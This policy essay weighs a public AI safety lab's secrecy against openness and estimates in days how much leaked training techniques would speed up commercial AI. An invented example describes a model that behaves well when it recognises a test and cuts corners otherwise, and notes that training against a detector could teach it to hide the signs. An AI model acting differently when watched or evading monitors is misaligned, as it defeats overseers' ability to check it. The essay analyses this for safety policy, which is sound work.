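### What secrecy costs a safety lab

The largest drawback of secrecy is that companies can't act on findings they don't have. A government can reduce this problem by sharing secrets with selected companies. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission began issuing permits that let companies see restricted nuclear data for civil uses, because Congress wanted them to build power stations. For AI, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the government could share intelligence with developers and give them more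 access to its staff vetting. A lab could then brief vetted employees at each company.

But a vetted employee who learns that a training method is dangerous must get colleagues to change it, and many of them would have to accept an expensive change without seeing the evidence because they lack clearance. The companies that received briefings would also be best able to use anything else they learned. The nuclear permits were meant to help industry, and a safety lab under similar political pressure could end up with an official programme for passing its findings to companies.

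Secrecy also removes outside checks. In the German graphite case, a closed group acted on a wrong measurement for years. A safety lab that wrongly concluded that a model was safe could do more damage than one that published the same mistake and heard from critics within a week. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes substitutes for outside checks in a single government project: an internal audit team, a separate group to estimate risks, a formal channel for dissent, and a board of technical experts with power to block training runs. These would catch some errors but would not settle public doubts, because outsiders would have to trust the auditors as well as the lab.

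Secrecy would also make recruitment harder. AI Frontiers reports that government background checks can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China, so the lab might be unable to clear many of the people it wanted. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Staff would also have few papers to show a future employer. The 1940 practice of publishing later under the original date would help only if the wait was short; Ellis died in November 1997, shortly before GCHQ made the invention public.

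Staff on loan from companies would be the hardest to fit into a closed lab. The lab would want them because they know how to train frontier models, but they would later return to their employers and, like other departing staff, keep their general know-how whatever the secrecy rules said. The lab could assign them to testing and interpretability instead of training, though it would then lose much of the expertise it had borrowed them for. It could also require a long gap before they resumed training work, which few companies would accept. A lab serious about secrecy would probably have to hire its training engineers outright.

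### Four results from one training run

A lab can usually publish some of its results and withhold others. Suppose a lab trains a large model and finds that it behaves well when it recognises a test and cuts corners when it doesn't. Staff build a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags when the model is treating a task as a test. They then find that adding disguised tests to the reinforcement learning mostly prevents the problem. The lab could afford the run only because an engineer had halved its cost by reusing the model's earlier attempts. The example is invented, but current research has produced results similar to each of these.

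| Result | Who should get it | What the lab shares | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Everyone, at once | The behaviour, how often it occurs, and roughly how capable the model was | That someone has trained a model this capable |
| Detector | Companies with similar models, and independent testers | The method, its error rates and some example tasks | A little about how such models work inside |
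| Prevention method | Everyone if it adds no general ability; otherwise companies already near this level | Instructions detailed enough to use | Part of the lab's post-training recipe |
| Efficiency trick | The lab's own training engineers | Nothing until another developer publishes it | That cheaper training is possible, if outsiders can work out the saving |

The easiest decision is to share the warning sign. Companies with similar models need to look for the same behaviour, and a description of it would barely help them train a stronger model.

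Sharing the detector needs more care. Each model has different internal activity, so a company would have to build its own version using the lab's method and example tasks. If it then trained its model to satisfy the detector, the model might learn to hide the signs, and the detector would stop working. The lab could therefore share the detector on condition that companies use it only for testing, and let independent testers keep a version that companies never see.

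The prevention method's effects on safety and capability may be impossible to separate. The lab should first train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them on ordinary programming and mathematics. If the difference is no larger than the usual variation between runs, the lab can publish the method. If the method makes the model clearly more capable, anyone who receives the protection will also receive the improvement. Offering the method first to companies that already have models of this kind would put it where the danger is greatest and give less help to companies further behind. The leading companies would still become more capable, and the lab would have to decide whether the added safety justified that.

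The efficiency trick has no safety value to weigh against the speed-up, so the lab should keep it secret. But a public body has to account for its spending. If its accounts show that the run cost $200 million, and companies know that such a capable model normally costs $400 million, they can infer that the lab has found a way to halve the cost. The lab could make this harder to infer by reporting only its total spending for the year, or by describing the model's abilities only roughly. But a rough description would also make the warning sign less useful, because companies need to know how capable a model has to be before the behaviour appears.

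Companies have strong reason to look for cheaper training, so one of them would probably find the trick before long. They have much less reason to look for a warning sign that might delay a product. If a lab kept all four results secret, companies would therefore take longest to find the warning sign, which is the result they would need most.

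## How much sooner companies would reach new capabilities

A training method that reaches companies from a government lab speeds up commercial AI only by the amount of time it saves them. Nobody has measured this saving for a public AI lab, but a simple formula can show which assumptions matter most and whether the saving is likely to be days, months or years.

### Turning a saving in computing into days

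Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of G each year, then after t years a company needs 1/Gᵗ of the original amount. A technique that saves a share s leaves the company needing 1 − s of it. Setting these equal gives the time that ordinary progress would have taken to produce the same saving:

t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(G)

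The technique may never get out, and companies may already have part of it. So the estimate also includes p, the chance that it gets out, and u, the share of its gain that companies lack:

days gained = 365 × p × u × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(G)

Suppose a technique saves 10% of training compute, G is 3, the chance of escape is 80%, and companies already have three quarters of the gain. The counterfactual speed-up is then about 7 days, or about 28 days if the technique is entirely new to companies. A 10% saving is plausible for one good idea, since the Apertus team needed several changes to save 30–40% of the training text on a small model. A closed lab might cut the chance of escape to 20%, which would divide both speed-ups by four.

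A technique from the lab can't put a company ahead by more than the time the company would have taken to find it independently, however good the technique is. If the technique arrives just after a long training run has begun, the company may have to wait until the next run to use it, and by then it may have found the technique anyway.

### How fast algorithms improve

Until recently, the consensus estimate of algorithmic progress was close to a factor of 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all between roughly 3 and 4. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of that fall, and better algorithms account for a factor of about 3.

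Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of 6, and about 9 by a second method. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, but it is for matching a capability that another model already has. That is often easier than reaching it first, so the figure suits trailing developers better than leading ones.

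All these numbers are based on little data. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they used, so a few models can determine a whole trend. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after a similarly capable competitor and used about a fifth of the computing. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244 million times in a year. Some methods also assume that every developer has equally good techniques at any given time, which is clearly false, and none fully captures improvements in post-training.

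Progress may also have accelerated this year. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A critic, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), thinks OpenAI simply put two years of accumulated research into practice at once and had spare computing power to use. Loss depends on computing power as well as technique, so the trend can't be converted directly into a value of G.

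The table repeats the example of a 10% saving with an 80% chance of escape, and its last column allows for growth in computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A company whose supply of chips is growing that fast would soon have reached the same capability without the technique.

| Yearly factor G | Basis | Days gained if companies lack a quarter | Days gained if companies lack all of it | The same, with computing growing fivefold |
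|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 11 | 44 | 13 |
| 3 | Older estimates | 7 | 28 | 11 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 | 17 | 9 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 2 | 8 | 6 |

With the newer best guess of 10, the original results of 7 and 28 days fall to about 3 and 13 days. Each technique saves fewer days when progress is faster, because ordinary research would make up for its absence sooner. But more progress happens in each of those days, so the lower numbers should be less reassuring to someone who cares about how capable models are at a given date.

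The table also shows that a large error in G changes the result only moderately, especially when computing is also growing. The size of the saving and the share that companies lack matter more.

### Many small savings and a few large ones

Most new techniques save little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a range of improvements on small models and found a combined gain of about 8 times, far below an earlier estimate of 22,000 times over a decade. Most of the difference comes from the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla study's better balance between model size and the amount of training text, because the benefits of both grow with the size of the training run.

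Data has also contributed more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's public training recipe with each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, better data made small-scale training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. A safety lab's methods for choosing and cleaning text might therefore be more useful to companies than its architecture.

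The largest savings can come from post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests. A tenfold saving would be worth a year if G were 10. With an 80% chance of escape and a rediscovery lag of six months, the expected gain would be nearly five months.

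Some techniques show their value only in a large run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A lab that trained at full scale could discover such a benefit when a university could not, but the leading companies also run experiments at that scale.

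### How quickly competitors catch up

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That is the gap between companies overall, and two companies can be level overall while each knows useful things that the other doesn't.

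The spread of reasoning models gives a better idea of how long one important technique takes to reach other companies. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, within months and with less computing power, though it may have trained partly on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic may have needed longer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of posts that is still being updated, notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suspects that both companies were benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic began doing so a year later. Others credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI tools that help with programming.

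Companies would probably take a few months to a year to rediscover a major technique that everyone can see working. They might take longer to find one that a lab had never demonstrated. Academics took longer than that to rediscover public-key cryptography, which Britain had developed in secret.

Developers outside the leading group can lag much further behind. The American start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open models. It matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the computing. With gaps this large, a technique that OpenAI already has could still be almost entirely new to several other developers, so one value of u can't describe the whole industry.

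### Research budgets, staff and automated research

Companies' budgets have grown far beyond what most governments are considering. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research. At that share, and at its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would be spending about $25 billion a year on such research. By comparison, the European Future AI Initiative has a little over €1 billion in initial funding.

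People who leave a lab can speed up research even if they bring no particular secret. Economists often assume that research output grows with the number of researchers raised to some power, called the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, companies that gained 2% more researchers would progress about 1% faster:

1.02^0.5 ≈ 1.01

That is between three and four days a year for as long as the extra people stay, or about 18 days over five years. The elasticity is below 1 because extra staff share the same chips and sometimes duplicate one another's work, but 0.5 is an assumption. The 2% must also be a net figure, after subtracting the experts the lab hired away from companies.

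An extra researcher may soon matter less, because AI now does part of the work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

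How far this has gone is still disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's own records of how they use AI. Extrapolations from benchmark scores imply that AI can reliably complete research tasks 33 to 41 times longer than those it handles inside the two companies. In the original version of AI 2027, a well-known forecast, the tasks are 111 to 114 times longer. Even so, if AI doubles the pace of research, a technique that would have taken a company six months to find might take only three. Automated research therefore shortens the rediscovery lag, as well as reducing the value of extra staff.

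### Why the speed-up could be negligible

A lab that stays behind the frontier will mostly learn things that leading companies already know. Suppose these companies already have 95% of the gain from the lab's typical finding. If G were 10, a finding that offers a 10% saving would then let them reach new capabilities less than a day sooner, and even ten such findings a year would make little difference.

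An estimate based on budgets gives a similar answer. Suppose, for illustration, that companies spend $100 billion a year on capabilities research and a government lab does $1 billion of equally useful work, all of which reaches them. This increases their research effort by 1%. If a 1% increase in effort speeds up progress by 0.5%, companies gain about two days a year. Duplicated work and publication delays would reduce that gain.

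Companies may also have more ideas than they can test. Epoch AI quotes an engineer who worked on GPT-4.5 as saying that many techniques look good at small scale but fail at large scale. If chips for experiments are the main constraint, another promising paper from a public lab would add one more idea waiting to be tested. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. If they are right, computing is a major constraint, though a limit on chips would also slow the search for new techniques.

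This is a good argument against worrying about ideas that a lab has tried only on small models. It applies less to a technique that the lab has tested in a frontier-sized run, because a company can then skip that test.

### When it could be serious

A single discovery by a lab ahead of companies could change those companies' plans. The tenfold saving from reasoning models is a reasonable example, and it would have let companies reach new capabilities months sooner. Such discoveries are rare, but a lab might be more likely than a company to make one if the lab spent heavily on unusual models, as Hammond wants.

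Many small techniques could have a similar effect. Suppose ten techniques reach companies each year, each saves 10%, and companies would have needed another six months to find each one. Companies would then have about five techniques at any time that they would otherwise lack. If those five are entirely new and G is 10, companies are about 80 days ahead of where they would have been. If companies already have three quarters of each gain, they are about 20 days ahead. This calculation counts only techniques that reach companies, so it does not include the probability that a technique leaves the lab. The lead stays the same while the lab keeps producing techniques at the same rate, and fades if the lab stops.

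Trailing developers could gain the most. A recipe that cut computing needs by 90% would move a developer that had none of it forward by about a year, again assuming that G is 10 and that the developer would not soon have rediscovered the recipe itself. As with published methods, the frontier would advance faster only if the new competition made the leaders hurry or raise more money. But a better recipe would also let more organisations train dangerous models, which matters even if the leaders carry on as before.

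A company could release a product sooner without developing dangerous AI much sooner. If it used a cheaper training method to cut its prices, for example, it might reach the next important capability only slightly earlier.

### What a six-week delay buys

For comparison, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that this postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect.

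The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues while the large run is delayed, so the run can use better methods when it starts. Similarly, a spillover that saves one company a month on one project may bring forward dangerous capabilities by far less than a month.

By this comparison, one leaked technique that helped companies reach new capabilities 3 to 7 days sooner could cancel out the benefit of Anthropic's delay. The two calculations are rough and measure somewhat different things. But it would be inconsistent to praise a six-week delay as an important safety measure and dismiss a spillover whose effect is the same size, or the other way round.

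Measures that apply to every model have more effect. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next. Lifland expects such a rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to a trial wait of 14 days, which would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it lasted. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait.

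A repeated 14-day wait therefore has more effect than a single six-week delay. Spillover probably works similarly, so a lab that steadily passes on ordinary improvements could speed up companies more than one that has a single leak.

### If companies agree to slow down

If companies were racing at full speed, they would soon find most of a lab's techniques themselves. If they had agreed to slow their research, they would take longer to find them, so each technique would save them more time. With G at 1.5 instead of 3, the 10% saving in the first example would be worth 19 days if companies lacked a quarter of it and 76 days if they lacked all of it.

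No such agreement exists yet. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December by publishing the company's own loss figures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

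A lab's findings could weaken such an agreement in ways that depend on what it limits:

- If it limits pretraining loss, companies could use the lab's post-training methods to make models more capable without breaking it. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable.
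- If it limits computing, a technique that saves 10% lets a company train the model that would previously have needed 11% more chips.
- If it limits capability directly, better techniques make no difference while the limit holds. But companies could move further and faster once it ended.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss but think companies could cheat. For example, a developer might train a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored poorly on ordinary text.

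Trust is another difficulty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all prefer a joint slowdown, though none wants to slow down alone. Anthropic has said that a pause would need all the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. If a public lab published a training recipe that helped a developer outside the slowdown agreement catch up, those inside would have a reason to leave. A government that wanted a slowdown would therefore need stricter publication rules for its own lab than it would in an open race.

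### How much safety would justify the speed-up

A simple calculation shows how much safety would have to gain for supporters of differential progress to accept a given speed-up. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in T days, and safety researchers work at a steady rate until then. If the lab brings the capability forward by d days, the total amount of safety research stays the same only if the lab raises the rate by

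d / (T − d).

| Speed-up | Extra safety research needed if the capability is a year away | If it is five years away |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% | 0.4% |
| 28 days | 8% | 1.6% |
| 180 days | 97% | 11% |

Time lost shortly before a dangerous capability arrives is much harder to make up. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, so the one-year column would apply to that capability.

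A well-funded lab could plausibly meet the lower requirements. Suppose companies spend $200 billion a year on research and development and, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, about 2% of that goes to safety. A lab that did $400 million of useful safety research would add 10% to the companies' $4 billion. But much of the lab's budget would pay for training models, which improves safety only if researchers learn something from those models that they couldn't have learned from companies' models. The findings also have to reach companies and change what they do.

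People who think safety mainly needs more time reject this trade. Lifland believes making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and he doesn't expect researchers to find a reliable way to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI doing some of the research. If important research steps have to happen in sequence, doubling the number of researchers won't make up for lost months. Amodei is more optimistic about what can be done quickly, but he has also argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

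Society also needs time for work other than safety research. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said AI development may have to slow so that society can "harden" against new capabilities. Banks and hospitals need to secure their computers, and legislators need to pass laws. A government lab's paper on deception does little to help with either, so if this work is urgent, the calculation understates the harm from a speed-up.

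Critics also have reason to distrust the estimates. The people most likely to calculate d want to train the model, and small changes in their assumptions can change the estimate from months to days. When Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. A public lab has less money at stake than Anthropic, but its managers would still want their project to continue. They would be more convincing if they published their assumptions before a large training run and let outsiders decide which methods to withhold because they would help companies too much.
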